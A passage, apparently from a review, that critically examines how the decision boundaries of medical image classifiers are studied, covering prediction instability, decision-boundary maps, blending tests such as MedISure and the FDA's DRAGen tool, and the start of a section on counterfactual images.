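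They called a case unstable if the 50 networks did not all give it the same diagnosis. The share of unstable cases ranged from 1.2% for one architecture on blood cells to 50% for another on breast ultrasound. One differing diagnosis out of 50 is enough to make a case unstable, so the 50% does not mean that any two networks would disagree about half the patients. Lockfisch and colleagues cite a theoretical result that better indicates typical disagreement. If the networks' probabilities are well calibrated as a group, two runs disagree roughly as often as each is wrong. At an accuracy of 89%, that would be about 11 patients in 100.

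With small samples, almost any two networks look equally good in the statistical test. Accuracy in one breast ultrasound group varied by up to 16% between networks, and even that difference was not significant, so some of those networks may really have been worse. The experiment may also understate the effect of a real update, which usually changes more than the starting weights of one layer.

Larger networks were more stable only when they were also more accurate. Lockfisch and colleagues compared versions of one architecture with 5.3 million and 19.5 million parameters. On retinal scans, the larger version raised accuracy from 86.7% to 91.1% and the share of stable cases by 9.9 percentage points. On X-rays, accuracy and overall stability barely changed, but 5.2% of the cases switched between stable and unstable. A larger network can therefore make results less reliable for some patients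 and more reliable for others, even when the averages barely change.

Lockfisch and colleagues recommend running several networks and referring a case to a doctor when too few of them agree. This would catch many of the unstable cases, but not the ones that all 50 networks got wrong in the same way.

Models are most likely to disagree near the decision boundary. *Diagnostics for Individual-Level Prediction Instability in Machine Learning for Healthcare* (2026) trained models repeatedly on simulated patients and on GUSTO-I, a dataset from a large trial of heart attack treatments. Even when only the random seed changed, individual risk predictions varied, and they varied more for neural networks than for logistic regression. The resulting decisions changed mostly for patients whose risk was near the clinical threshold, because a slight shift in the boundary after retraining can move these patients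 to the other side.

Two networks can also agree at one decision threshold and disagree at another. In *Robust Nonparametric Hypothesis Testing to Understand Variability in Training Neural Networks*, Banerjee, Cannon and colleagues (2023) trained 100 small networks in each of several set-ups on two classes of photographs. Some networks with similar accuracy and churn had noticeably different gaps between their two class scores. If a clinic moved the threshold, such networks could start giving different results for the same patients.

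### Maps of a whole dataset

A decision map, also called a decision boundary map, shows every input in a dataset on one page. Machado, Behrisch and Telea (2024), in *Exploring Classifiers with Differentiable Decision Boundary Maps*, describe the usual steps:

1. A projection method places each input x at a point P(x) on the page. The usual choices are t-SNE and UMAP, which try to keep each input close to its nearest neighbours but distort longer distances.
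2. A second program, the inverse projection, learns to turn a position on the page back into an input. It aims to make the reconstruction of each P(x) as close as possible to x.
3. The inverse projection produces an input for every pixel of the page, including the empty areas between the data points.
4. The classifier labels each of these inputs, and the program colours the pixel by class. Brightness can show the classifier's confidence.

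Many maps use the neural network from *UnProjection* (2021) for the inverse projection, because it is much faster than earlier methods and works with any projection.

Unlike Rodriguez and colleagues' t-SNE plots, a decision map runs the original classifier, although the inputs it runs it on are artificial.

### Arranging the data as the classifier sees it

Ordinary projections group images by overall similarity, which for photographs often means colour and brightness. This mixes images from different classes and breaks the map into tiny, scattered regions. *DeepView* (Schulz, Hinder and Hammer, 2019) addresses this by including the classifier's output in the distance between two images.

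DeepView measures the distance between two images by dividing the straight line between them into small steps. At each step it adds the change in the image, weighted 65%, to the change in the classifier's probabilities, weighted 35%, and the distance is the sum over all steps. Two ships with a "car" region between them therefore count as far apart, even though the classifier gives both the same label. UMAP then arranges the images using these distances. For the inverse projection, DeepView blends images, giving more weight to those near the chosen position on the page.

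Schulz and colleagues tested DeepView on a 20-layer network and 300 CIFAR-10 photographs. They predicted the network's label for each image from its five nearest neighbours on the map and were right 96.3% of the time, compared with 18.3% for UMAP with ordinary pixel distances. This improvement is partly built in, because DeepView uses the network's predictions to arrange the images. Neatly separated classes on a DeepView map are therefore no evidence that the classes are easy to tell apart.

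A harder test is whether the background colours are right. The classifier gave the reconstructed image the same label as the original 99.5% of the time at the positions of images used to build the map, but 83.3% of the time at the positions of about 90 images left out of that step. The second figure is imprecise because it comes from so few images, but it suggests that roughly one in six background labels is wrong even where real images fall.

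The map did reveal a planted fault. Schulz and colleagues trained a network on pictures of clothing after adding a small pattern to some of the bags and labelling them as trousers. The network was still 90% accurate on normal test images, but on the map a group of bags appeared next to the trousers, and the reconstructed images there had the pattern in the top right corner. A hospital's marker on an X-ray could act as a similar shortcut. However, the researchers knew what to look for, and 20 of the 600 images on the map contained the pattern. If none had, the fault would probably have stayed hidden.

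Another map showed an adversarial example, a ship classified as a car, on an island of "car" inside the "ship" region. Schulz and colleagues compare the island to the pockets some researchers have proposed. But an island on a map is weak evidence for a pocket, because Fawzi and colleagues could connect every adversarial example they tested to a real image of its predicted class.

### What a plain map hides

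Two pixels that are neighbours on a map may stand for very different inputs. A map can also show high confidence in places where there were no similar training data. Machado and colleagues add further layers of colour to reveal these problems. For the reconstructed input at each pixel, their program calculates:

- the distance to the nearest boundary in the full input space, using DeepFool
- the distance to the nearest training input, and to the nearest one with the predicted class
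- how far the reconstructed input moves for a small movement on the page
- how sharply each class score changes with the input.

For a network trained on handwritten digits, confidence was close to 100% almost everywhere on the map except at the boundaries. But the map's first layer showed that some whole regions were close to a boundary in input space, even at pixels far from any boundary on the map. The second layer would be useful in medicine because it would flag out-of-distribution patients, like the one at (0, 40).

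Machado and colleagues tested whether the layers predict how retraining changes the map. Adding 10 mislabelled images to 5,000 training images visibly changed the map when the new images came from a sensitive area. Adding 100 from an insensitive area changed little. Retraining alone can move boundaries, so the second result usefully suggests that the first was not just chance. However, the evidence is only a handful of examples on simple images.

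### Maps built on Shapley values

*ShapDBM* (Watkin, Archambault and Telea, 2026) takes the classifier into account in another way, by arranging images according to their Shapley values instead of their pixels. These values estimate how much each pixel contributed to the classifier's output by comparing the output with and without that pixel across many combinations of the other pixels. Images therefore end up close together if the classifier relied on similar features. The inverse projection still produces ordinary images.

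They measured map accuracy, the share of images that fall on the colour of their predicted class:

| Images | Classifier's accuracy | Map accuracy from pixels | Map accuracy from Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 99.6% | 96.8% | 91.8% |
| House numbers | 95.3% | 25.3% | 85.4% |
| Four classes of photographs | 89.9% | 49.4% | 44.4% |

The pixel-based map of house numbers was so fragmented that it made a good classifier look like a bad one. The new map was far better, but the method did slightly worse on the other two datasets. On photographs, both maps were wrong more than half the time. The new method was also slow, taking about 21 hours for the house numbers.

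The reconstructed house numbers lost much of their colour, and the reconstructed photographs did not resemble the originals. Watkin and colleagues argue that this poor quality is not a problem, because a map should capture the classifier's behaviour rather than the data, and inputs further from the data are more informative about that behaviour. Their argument is reasonable for a developer exploring the classifier, but less convincing for a hospital, which needs to know what happens on images that a scanner can produce.

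On the map of house numbers, the digits 3 and 7 had separate regions for light digits on dark backgrounds and dark digits on light ones. Watkin and colleagues retrained the classifier with a filter that removed brightness from the 3s and 7s, and accuracy rose by 1.3%. Earlier researchers had gained 0.65% by filtering every digit. The comparison may be unfair, because filtering only the 3s and 7s requires knowing which images show them before classification. If the test images were also filtered by their true label, the classifier could have used the missing brightness to identify the 3s and 7s.

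### The surface objection

A more basic limitation of decision maps is that they can miss a boundary entirely. Suppose patients have three laboratory values, a, b and c, and a projection places each patient on the page by a and b alone. To turn a position back into a patient, the inverse projection must assign a single value of c, probably one close to the average. If the average is 0 everywhere and the classifier flags patients whose c is above 2, the whole map will show "negative", and the patients it flags will appear as dots on that negative background.

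Wang and Telea (2024), in *Fundamental Limitations of Inverse Projections and Decision Maps*, show that this problem affects all three map-making methods they tested, including DeepView. They first used three measurements of each iris flower, so they could draw the entire input space. Each map covered a curved sheet passing through the data, so the boundary on the map was only the line where that sheet cut through the real boundary. One classifier, a decision tree, had a region in two separate pieces, but only one of the three maps showed both.

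For data with more dimensions, Wang and Telea estimated how many directions each map covers. At each pixel, they took the 120 nearest reconstructed inputs and counted the directions needed to account for 95% of the variation between them. For two of the methods, the count was 2 almost everywhere. DeepView averaged about 2.2, with higher values near the data points, but the count was also close to 2 when they zoomed in on two of those areas. By the same measure, the handwritten digits themselves varied in about 53 directions.

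Wang and Telea argue that the result was not inevitable, even though a page has only two dimensions. They point out that mathematicians have constructed curves that pass through every point of a square, and that similar constructions exist in higher dimensions. However, a real map has too few pixels for such a construction to help. Showing just two positions along each of the roughly 20 directions in which chest X-rays vary would take 2^20, or 1,048,576, pixels, and Wang and Telea's maps had 250,000.

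A better reply is that a map does not need to cover the whole input space if its sheet passes through the parts that matter. DeepView's sheet stays close to the data, while the other two methods produce smoother sheets that lie further from it. *Investigating Desirable Properties of Inverse Projections and Decision Maps* reports a general trade-off in which smoother sheets fit the data less well. *Quantitative and Qualitative Comparison of Decision-Map Techniques for Explaining Classification Models* also found that none of the three methods was best on every measure. Wang and Telea point out that none of the methods is designed to target the areas near the real boundary, which are arguably the most interesting.

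Watkin and colleagues accept that each of their maps also shows a single surface. They argue that a different surface gives a different but equally valid map. Each map is valid for the classifier's labels on its own surface, but a region missing from one map may appear on another.

### Moving the surface

Wang, Dennig and colleagues (2026) respond to the objection in *LCIP* by letting the user move the sheet. Their program learns a code of 16 numbers, z, for the information that the projection discards. In the example with three laboratory values, z would record c. A second network, the decoder, reconstructs an input from its position on the page and its code. During training, a third network is trained to predict the position from the code, and the program adjusts the code to make this difficult, so that z contains mainly information that the position lacks.

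For an empty position p, the program estimates the code z_p from nearby data points. The user then chooses a source position s and a real input t as the target. The program reconstructs the input at p as

Decoder(p, z_p + αK(z_t − z_s)),

where α is a slider that sets how strongly to pull towards the target. K is 1 at the source and shrinks towards 0 further away, so distant parts of the map hardly change. In the laboratory example, choosing a target patient with c = 3 and moving the slider to 1 would lift the sheet to c = 3 around the source, and a "positive" region would appear there.

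Without the slider, the inputs covered about two dimensions, as Wang and Telea had found for other methods. Combining 50 slider settings for one target increased this to about three. Users can explore other directions by choosing other targets, but they have to know which directions to try, and each setting still shows one sheet.

Wang and colleagues demonstrated the moving map on a classifier of artificial three-dimensional data with six classes. Their larger test, with 15 participants, used pictures of animal faces. The participants could not reliably distinguish the generated images from real ones, and all of them transferred a facial expression from one dog to another. This suggests the reconstructed images were realistic, but the study did not test whether the tool helps people find a classifier's mistakes.

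### Choosing between a plane and a map

A plane is better for measurement because its distances are correct and a researcher can average results over hundreds of planes, as Burgon and colleagues do for chest X-rays. But each plane shows only three inputs and the blends between and around them. A dataset of 1,000 images contains about 166 million sets of three, so a plane chosen by hand can easily be atypical.

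A map shows all 1,000 images at once, so it is better for finding groups that nobody thought to look for, such as the bags next to the trousers. The size of a class's area on the map has no fixed meaning, though. On Watkin and colleagues' map of handwritten digits, "8" took up most of the space between the groups, although only about a tenth of the images are 8s. That may reflect how the classifier treats unfamiliar shapes, or just the blurred images that the inverse projection produced there.

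A map can therefore suggest a fault but not confirm it. If one hospital's healthy patients appeared beside the pneumonia cases on a map of chest X-rays, a researcher could draw planes through X-rays from both groups to see where the prediction changes. To find out whether the hospital's marker was responsible, they would have to remove it from the original X-rays and run the classifier again.

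## Testing medical classifiers on blends of patients' images

A blend of two scans is a weighted average of their pixels. A tester can find where the diagnosis changes by gradually changing the weights and running the classifier on each blend. In the two-value classifier, a blend of the positive patient at (4, 4) and a negative patient at (2, 4) is positive only if the first patient's share is above 62.5%. If a much sicker patient at (10, 4) replaces the first, a share of about 16% is enough. The boundary is the same in both cases, so the share at which the diagnosis changes depends on the patients chosen as well as on the classifier.

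Two teams have used this idea to build tests for medical classifiers. One, mostly from NHS England, which runs England's public health service, blends scans from opposite classes. The other, at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), blends X-rays from patients of the same class.

### From a training method to a test

Blending began as a way to train networks. *mixup* (2017) trained networks on weighted averages of two images, with their labels averaged in the same proportions. This reduced errors on new photographs, speech and tables of data. It also made networks less sensitive to adversarial examples and less likely to memorise wrong labels.

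Researchers later used blends to test trained networks. Natekar and Sharma won a competition on predicting how well networks handle new data, partly by measuring each network's accuracy on blends of two training images from the same class. *Gi and Pal Scores* (2021) extended their approach to a range of blending proportions and to blends of images from different classes.

Varying the weights of a blend can reveal differences between classifiers that half-and-half blends miss. *Predicting Deep Neural Network Generalization with Perturbation Response Curves* (2021) describes pairs of networks that were about equally accurate on half-and-half blends, although one lost much more accuracy than the other on new data. That network's accuracy also fell faster as the share of the second image grew. Both medical tests vary the weights, so they could detect such a difference.

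This research supports only a loose connection between a classifier's performance on blends and its performance on new data. *On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks* concludes that current measures of this kind are not robust enough to work across different architectures and datasets. Training on blends is also common, and a network trained that way may do well on a blending test without doing equally well on patients' images.

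### Blending scans from opposite classes

In *MedISure*, Byfield, Poulett and colleagues (2023) call their method Mix-Up Boundary Analysis. They adapted it from ordinary software testing, where testers focus on the values where a program's behaviour changes, because faults often occur there.

Their main example is a classifier that detects tumours in brain scans. They retrained a large network, originally trained on everyday photographs, on part of a set of 253 brain images, 155 of which showed a tumour. The test set contained 17 scans without a tumour and 21 with one. They blended each tumour-free scan with each tumour scan at 60 different weights, producing 21,420 blends from 357 pairs. When two neighbouring blends received different diagnoses, they recorded the midpoint of the two weights as a boundary point.

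A histogram of these points shows where the diagnosis usually changes. In Byfield and colleagues' results, the scale runs from 0 (a pure scan without a tumour) to 1 (a pure scan with one). They expect a good classifier to switch at about 0.5, because small disturbances such as noise are then least likely to push an image of either class across the boundary.

That expectation is questionable, because a bright tumour may still be visible at 30% of its normal strength, and a radiologist might reasonably call such a blend a tumour. In the two-value example, the switch also moved from 62.5% to 16% when a sicker patient replaced a mildly ill one, so an average of 0.5 could reflect the mix of mild and severe cases in the test set as much as the quality of the classifier.

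The team compared two versions of the brain classifier. The first was 97% accurate and usually switched slightly below 0.5, which they interpret as a tendency to detect tumours that are not there. The second was 71% accurate and switched at about 0.3 on average, which they interpret as a bias towards "no tumour". These interpretations conflict because both versions switch below 0.5. A classifier that switches at 0.3 labels a blend that is 65% tumour-free as "tumour", so by the team's reasoning about the first version, the second should have an even stronger tendency to detect tumours that are not there.

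The classifiers' mistakes on real scans could answer the question, but there are very few. With 38 test scans, an accuracy of 97% means one mistake and 71% means 11. Byfield and colleagues do not report how many of the 11 were missed tumours. The 21,420 blends do not make up for the small number of scans, because they all come from the same 38.

A second histogram counts wrong predictions at each weight. It is harder to interpret because a blend of a healthy scan and a diseased one has no true diagnosis, and the paper does not define a wrong prediction. If the correct class is the one with the larger share of the blend, a classifier that switches near 0.5 will make most of its errors there, so the second histogram adds little to the first.

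The method may be more useful for finding individual fragile predictions. Byfield and colleagues also tested an 80% accurate breast-cancer classifier with three classes (benign, malignant and normal), blending scans from two classes at a time. Some predictions changed while the "normal" scan still made up 80% to 100% of the blend. They suggest that the classifier had wrongly labelled these scans "normal", so blending in a small share of another class was enough to change its answer. A hospital could send such scans to a radiologist, although the paper does not test how many mistakes this would catch.

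Mix-Up Boundary Analysis needs only the predicted class, so an outside auditor could apply it to a commercial product that does not reveal its scores. The paper describes it as a test of fairness, but the experiments compare diagnoses, not groups of patients. *MEDISURE*, the later conference version, says more cautiously that the method could be used for audits, possibly with more advanced ways of blending. The team also released its code and planned tests on more medical datasets.

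### Blending X-rays from the same class

Burgon and colleagues avoid the problem of the missing diagnosis by blending only patients who share a class. If three people all have COVID, the researchers can use "COVID-positive" as the reference for every blend of their X-rays, even though no blend has a true label of its own. The procedure has four steps:

1. Choose three X-rays at random from patients of the same sex, race, age group and COVID status, such as Black women in their 40s with COVID.
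2. Create artificial images, called virtual samples, at evenly spaced points on the plane through the three X-rays.
3. Run the classifier on the virtual samples and calculate the share it assigns to each class. This is the decision region composition.
4. Repeat with many triplets and average the results for each class.

Suppose a classifier labels 90% of the virtual samples around women "female", but only 60% of those around men "male". "Female" is then the preferred class because it takes up a disproportionate share of the space around the test data. The classifier is predicted to label too many unfamiliar patients "female" as well.

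The composition would reveal nothing new about a linear classifier, whose decision regions are convex. If such a classifier classifies three women correctly, it also classifies every blend of their images correctly. A virtual sample inside the triangle formed by three X-rays can get the wrong class only if the region is not convex or the classifier was wrong about at least one of the three. The second possibility is common when accuracy is low. At 64% accuracy, the classifier would be right about all three patients in only about a quarter of triplets.

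The software may also sample points outside the triangle. Its documentation, *Data Input*, lists the default shape as a rectangle with five steps between images. A triangle fills at most half of a rectangle drawn around it, and the points outside the triangle are not true blends because at least one image has a negative weight. In the earlier example with patients at (0, 0), (4, 0) and (1, 5), the corner at (4, 5) is the third patient's image plus three quarters of the second, minus three quarters of the first. With X-rays, this subtraction can leave a faint negative of one patient's ribs on the image. These points may show how the classifier behaves slightly beyond the data, but they are even less like real X-rays than blends are.

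### The chest X-ray experiment

The team trained classifiers to predict COVID status, sex, race and age group from X-rays. Only COVID status is a diagnosis, but all four are convenient for testing the method because patients' records contain the right answers. The X-rays came from one public repository, with one image for each of about 11,500 patients.

To imitate a limited dataset, Burgon and colleagues developed the classifiers using only Black and white patients in their 40s or 60s. With two options for each of the four attributes, these data covered 16 subgroups. The other patients, about 7,800 people of other races or ages, served as the unfamiliar population.

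The team used half of the represented patients for training, 10% for choosing models and thresholds, 20% for the triplets, and the final 20% as a separate test set. They repeated the division to get 25 combinations of training and evaluation data. For each combination, they trained an ensemble of 20 ResNet-18 networks and averaged their scores to reduce the effect of the random seed. The thresholds balanced the two error rates, so they didn't enlarge either class's region.

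They used 50 triplets from each subgroup, or 800 for each combination. Adding more triplets hardly changed the composition in the one ensemble they checked, but there may still have been too few patients. The smallest subgroup contained 87 people, and a fifth of that is about 17. Fifty triplets have 150 places, so each of those 17 patients would appear about nine times on average.

Every task had a preferred class, which stayed the same across the data splits: "negative" for COVID status, "female" for sex, "white" for race and "60s" for age. The first three were also preferred in a further trial, which had more patients in each subgroup because it ignored age. In a preliminary study, the team had also found that "female" and one of two types of X-ray equipment dominated.

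### Errors on unfamiliar patients

The most important question is whether the preferred class predicts a classifier's errors on patients outside its development data. The table compares accuracy on the represented patients whose images formed the triplets with accuracy on unfamiliar patients. For race, the unfamiliar patients are Black and white people of other ages. For age, they are people of other races in their 40s or 60s.

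| Task | Preferred class / other class | Accuracy on represented patients | Accuracy on unfamiliar patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| COVID status | negative / positive | 64.1% / 63.8% | 75.7% / 57.2% |
| Sex | female / male | 89.9% / 86.6% | 91.5% / 80.4% |
| Race | white / Black | 79.2% / 80.0% | 76.8% / 78.6% |
| Age | 60s / 40s | 79.9% / 73.6% | 78.6% / 75.6% |

COVID status is the strongest example in favor of the method. The classifier was equally accurate on positive and negative patients from familiar groups, so ordinary testing did not reveal the gap of 18.5 percentage points between them on unfamiliar patients. The composition correctly indicated the direction of this gap. However, the classifier was 64% accurate, which is not much better than chance, so it is uncertain whether the result applies to models good enough for clinical use.

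For sex, the gap grew from 3.3 to 11.1 points, again in the predicted direction. In this case, ordinary testing had already partly revealed the disparity, since the classifier was more accurate on women by 3.3 points among these patients and 5.2 points in the separate test set.

The other two tasks do not support the prediction. The classifier was slightly less accurate on unfamiliar white patients than on Black ones, although "white" was the preferred class. For age, the gap in favour of the 60s fell from 6.3 points to 3.0 on unfamiliar patients. Accuracy varied by about four to seven points between data splits, so neither gap on unfamiliar patients is clearly different from zero. The preferred class predicted a large gap in two of the four tasks, and only the gap for COVID status was unexpected.

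Burgon and colleagues also tested what they call cross-reactivity by running the classifiers on patients for whom neither answer was correct. The race classifier could only answer "Black" or "white", and it labelled 71.0% of patients of other races "white", as the composition suggested. But 265 of these 306 patients were Asian, so this is mainly a finding about Asian patients. Their X-rays may have more in common with those of white patients in this repository for a reason other than race, such as the hospitals they attended.

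The evidence from age is weaker. The classifier gave the label "60s" to 56.2% of patients in their 50s, which is close to an even split. It also gave that label to 12.9% of patients under 40, and labelled 5.5% of patients aged 70 or over "40s". These figures show a slight bias towards "60s", but the classifier put most patients in the group nearest their real age.

### Explaining the mixed results

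The team suggests that the classifiers performed adequately on patients who differed from the development data in one attribute, but poorly on those who differed in more than one. Patients in the tests of race and age differed in only one attribute, while those in the tests of COVID status and sex could differ in both race and age.

The team's patient counts make this explanation unlikely. Of about 7,800 unfamiliar patients, about 7,480 differed in age alone and fewer than 200 differed in both attributes. Among those with COVID, about 100 out of 4,100 differed in both. Even if the classifier had misdiagnosed all 100, its accuracy on positive patients would have fallen by less than two points, but it fell by more than six. The further trial that ignored age is also evidence against the explanation, because its unfamiliar patients differed only in race and the team still saw too many predictions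 of the preferred class for sex and COVID status.

Differences in age and race between the COVID-positive and COVID-negative patients could explain part of the COVID gap. By the same counts, 48% of the unfamiliar COVID-negative patients were 70 or older, compared with 32% of the positive ones, and 73% were white, compared with 40%. If the classifier's scores depend on age or race, its accuracy would differ between these groups for reasons unrelated to the preferred class. Comparing positive and negative patients of the same age and race would help separate the two effects.

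The COVID result also looks like a shift in scores. Accuracy rose by about 12 points on negative patients and fell by about 7 on positive ones, so the average of the two rose slightly. Raising the threshold would have had a similar effect, as with the two versions of the tuberculosis detector. The area under the ROC curve, which measures how well a classifier ranks patients, did not fall substantially in any of the tasks, so a hospital might correct much of the problem by choosing a new threshold on its own patients.

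Shifts like this occur in practice. *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology*, a review of six studies, describes a chest CT classifier that distinguished COVID, influenza and normal scans. On outside data, its area under the curve barely changed, from 0.91 to 0.90, but its sensitivity fell from 87.9% to 83.4% and its specificity rose from 87.2% to 91.2%. A hospital would benefit from knowing in advance that a classifier will miss more disease and raise fewer false alarms. Burgon and colleagues' method aims to provide such a warning, but they have not tested it on this classifier.

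### Where a preferred class might come from

Burgon and colleagues do not know what determines which class is preferred. They suspect a factor that stayed the same across data splits, such as the architecture, the repository or the training method, because the preferred classes were consistent across those splits.

Research on unfamiliar inputs suggests one possible mechanism. *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (2023) reports that as inputs become less like the training data, a network's predictions often approach a constant. That constant is often close to the best prediction the network could make without seeing any input. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) argues that such a plausible default can be more dangerous than wildly wrong output because it arouses less suspicion.

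If a classifier defaults to the same class for blends and for unfamiliar patients, the class it prefers on blends should predict its errors on those patients. Nobody seems to have tested this on Burgon and colleagues' classifiers. A simple check would be to make X-rays gradually less recognisable and see whether the classifier increasingly predicts that class.

However, a perfectly accurate classifier can also have a preferred class. The earlier classifier calls a patient normal when a² + b² is below 25, where a and b are deviations from the average. If this rule is exactly right, patients at (6, 0), (−3, 5.2) and (−3, −5.2) are all abnormal, each in a different way. Yet about 96% of the triangle between them is normal, because their deviations cancel out when blended. Every blend of three normal patients is also normal, so "normal" is strongly preferred.

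Despite this preference, the classifier correctly labels every patient far from the average as abnormal, which is the opposite of what the composition would suggest. The preference therefore does not mean that the classifier will miss disease in unfamiliar patients. The same could happen whenever healthy patients fall within a narrow range and disease can depart from it in many directions.

Something similar may occur in X-rays. If three patients with COVID each have a cloudy patch in a different part of the lungs, an equal blend shows three patches at a third of their strength. A classifier that labels this image "negative" may be responding reasonably to the faintness of the patches. Classifiers could therefore favor "negative" on blends for many diseases, whether or not they tend to miss those diseases in real patients. To find out how much of this preference comes from fading, a researcher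 could blend only X-rays with patches in the same place.

### Whether a blend can stand in for a patient

A blend of three patients' chest X-rays shows three overlapping rib cages, so it doesn't look like an X-ray of any real patient. People also find blends hard to classify. *Human-in-the-Loop Mixup* (2022) found that people labeling blends of two images often gave some probability to classes that neither original belonged to. The proportions of a blend are therefore a poor guide to what a person would see in it.

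Burgon and colleagues accept that virtual samples are not realistic patients, but argue that the samples combine characteristics of real patients and stay near the data manifold because the three X-rays anchor them there. The classifier's behaviour in that area is more relevant to patients than its behaviour on random noise.

The reply is partly right. If three X-rays are all a distance d apart, their equal blend is 0.58d from each, so it is closer to them than they are to one another. But blending three images does not bring the samples closer to real X-rays than blending two, contrary to what the team suggests, because the midpoint between two X-rays is 0.5d from each.

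Distance in pixels is also a poor measure of realism. The data manifold is curved, and the midpoint of a straight line between two points on a curved surface usually lies off it, just as the midpoint of a straight line between two cities lies underground. A straight line between two patients' images can therefore pass through implausible images.

Another difficulty is that new patients may not lie between known ones. *Deep Learning Generalization and the Convex Hull of Training Sets* (2021) finds that classifying new images in standard datasets generally requires moderate extrapolation, because no blend of the training images matches them exactly. Burgon and colleagues also want to learn about unusual patients, but averaging images weakens whatever is unusual about each patient, so their blends are more alike than the real X-rays.

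Other experiments suggest that blends still have some use as probes. Somepalli and colleagues' networks disagreed about as often on blends as on cropped or blurred photographs. *Neural Expansion* (2026) examined straight paths from training images to test images of the same class. On some paths the prediction never changed, but on others it changed several times, revealing a fragmented region that the end points alone would not show. Blends can therefore expose irregular behaviour, but researchers still have to show that it affects patients.

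Conclusions drawn from blended images depend heavily on assumptions about the blends, as early work by Burgon, Petrick and colleagues illustrates. In *Predicting AI model behavior on unrepresented subgroups* (2023), they blended X-rays from patients of different sexes or races and measured a COVID classifier's confidence. They assumed that confidence would fall on the mixed images if biological differences between the groups affected the classifier. It did not fall much, so they concluded that biological differences were not a confounding factor.

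This conclusion is stronger than the evidence supports. Neural networks can be highly confident when they are wrong, as when one labelled the terrier a goose. Steady confidence on a blended X-ray could mean that sex and race have no effect on the classifier, or only that its confidence does not respond to strange images. Generating realistic X-rays instead of blends would reduce this ambiguity, but the images would depend on how well the generator had learned anatomy.

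### What the composition cannot measure

Burgon and colleagues acknowledge that they studied only one architecture, one repository and one type of X-ray equipment, and that their subgroups leave out differences between hospitals and in image quality. These differences often matter when a classifier moves to a new site.

The method cannot rank two classifiers by how well they generalise either. A classifier that assigns 70% of the virtual samples to "negative" might still generalise better than one that assigns 60%, because the composition indicates the likely direction of errors, not how often they will occur. Measuring generalisation would require knowing how far beyond the data a classifier remains reliable, and how far the intended patients lie from the data in the same direction. Researchers have no accepted way to measure either distance.

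The number of patients needed for a reliable composition is also unknown. This is a serious gap for a method designed for small datasets, because the virtual samples can only be as varied as the X-rays they come from. If no patient in the test set has a pacemaker, the blends can't show how the classifier responds to pacemakers.

No independent replication of either blending method seems to have been published, though it would help answer many of these questions. The team that developed the FDA's tool did all the testing that the FDA cites for it. Others could repeat the work, because the *DRAGen* code is public and comes with example images from another collection. In a convincing replication, researchers would record the classifier's preferred class before testing it at a new hospital, then check whether that preference predicted the errors better than the ordinary gap in accuracy between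 the two classes.

### DRAGen and the review of medical devices

The FDA offers the method as a free software tool called DRAGen, short for Decision Region Analysis for Generalizability. According to the FDA catalogue entry of September 2025, it is meant to indicate whether false positives or false negatives are more likely when a classifier is used on patients missing from its development and test data. A developer supplies the trained model, a set of images, and a file listing patients' classes and subgroups, and receives the composition for each group. The tool accepts only two-class image classifiers. The entry repeats that the number of samples needed is unknown.

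The FDA describes its *Regulatory Science Tools Catalog* as a peer-reviewed resource for areas where recognised standards and qualified tools do not yet exist. It says it has not evaluated whether the tools are suitable for any specific use, so a listing is not an endorsement for use in device applications. A company that wants to include a DRAGen analysis in an application can ask the agency for feedback first.

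Formal qualification would carry much more weight. Under its Medical Device Development Tools (MDDT) programme, the FDA reviews the evidence for a tool and decides whether its measurements are scientifically plausible in a defined context. Companies can then use a qualified tool in that context without proving its suitability again. DRAGen is not qualified, so a company using it would have to justify both the method and its interpretation of the results.

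The wider rules for AI devices are also unfinished. In January 2025 the FDA published *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, draft guidance on what companies should submit for such devices, with an appendix on validating performance. Taylor (2026) reported in October, in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, that completing it is one of the agency's top priorities for the 2027 fiscal year.

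For now, a developer could use DRAGen to decide which patients to recruit next. If a COVID classifier tends to label blends "negative", the developer might collect more X-rays of COVID-positive patients from poorly represented groups and measure how many cases the classifier misses. This test would still be worthwhile if the composition were balanced, because the race classifier's tendency to label blends "white" did not predict its errors on patients of unfamiliar ages.

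## Generating realistic medical images that change the diagnosis

Researchers generate counterfactual images, which are realistic versions of an original image, altered so that the classifier puts them in a different class. If a classifier calls a skin lesion malignant, the counterfactual might show the same lesion in a paler, more even brown, a difference that a dermatologist can see and name, and the classifier would call this version benign. Researchers use these images because a doctor learns little from a closest boundary point that looks identical to the original X-ray, or from a blend that shows three overlapping rib cages.

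Requiring realism changes which boundary point counts as closest. Suppose that the laboratory values a and b always add up to 8 in real patients. The patient at (4, 4) fits this rule, but the closest boundary point, (3.52, 3.64), does not. Among realistic patients b = 8 − a, so the score simplifies to s = 0.2a − 0.2, which reaches zero at (1, 7). That point is 4.24 units from the patient, about seven times as far as the unrestricted one. The explanation now involves a much lower a and a much higher b, rather than slightly lower values of both.

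Nobody can write down such a rule for X-rays, so a program has to learn from examples what realistic images look like.

### Changing the answer with little irrelevant change

Golland (2001), in *Discriminative Direction for Kernel Classifiers*, worked on an early version of this problem. She looked for the direction that moves an input towards the other class while changing as little else as possible. Her classifiers were support vector machines, which compare a new input x with training examples x_k and compute the score

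f(x) = Σ α_k y_k K(x, x_k) + c.

Here y_k is the example's class (1 or −1), α_k is its learned weight, K measures similarity and c is a constant.

This is equivalent to mapping every input into a space with more dimensions, where the boundary is flat. A small change to x moves the corresponding point in that space, and only the part of the movement at right angles to the boundary changes the score. Among all changes to x of the same small size, Golland chose the one that causes the least movement parallel to the boundary.

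For a linear classifier, the irrelevant part can be zero, and the best direction for the patient at (4, 4) is (−0.8, −0.6), straight towards the closest boundary point. Golland showed that the best direction is also the gradient for the widely used Gaussian kernel, K(x, x_k) = exp(−‖x − x_k‖²/γ). The gradient is

∇f(x) = −(2/γ) Σ α_k y_k K(x, x_k)(x − x_k).

Adversarial attacks on neural networks also follow gradients, but their changes look like noise. The formula helps explain why Golland's changes did not. Unlike a neural network's gradient, it adds up differences between x and real training examples, giving more weight to examples similar to x. If the examples are outlines of an organ, each difference shows how one real organ differs from another.

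Golland applied the method to the hippocampus, a brain structure involved in memory. She trained a classifier on its outline in MRI scans of people with schizophrenia and matched controls, then examined the examples closest to the boundary. Changing mainly the bulbous "head" made a patient's right hippocampus look more like a control's. The opposite change made a control's look more like a patient's, and the next four examples from each group gave nearly the same result. The result shows what the classifier learned, but not whether it holds for other patients, because Golland doesn't report the number of people or the classifier's accuracy.

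### Encoding, moving and decoding an image

Newer methods use a generator, a neural network trained to produce realistic images. A typical method has four steps:

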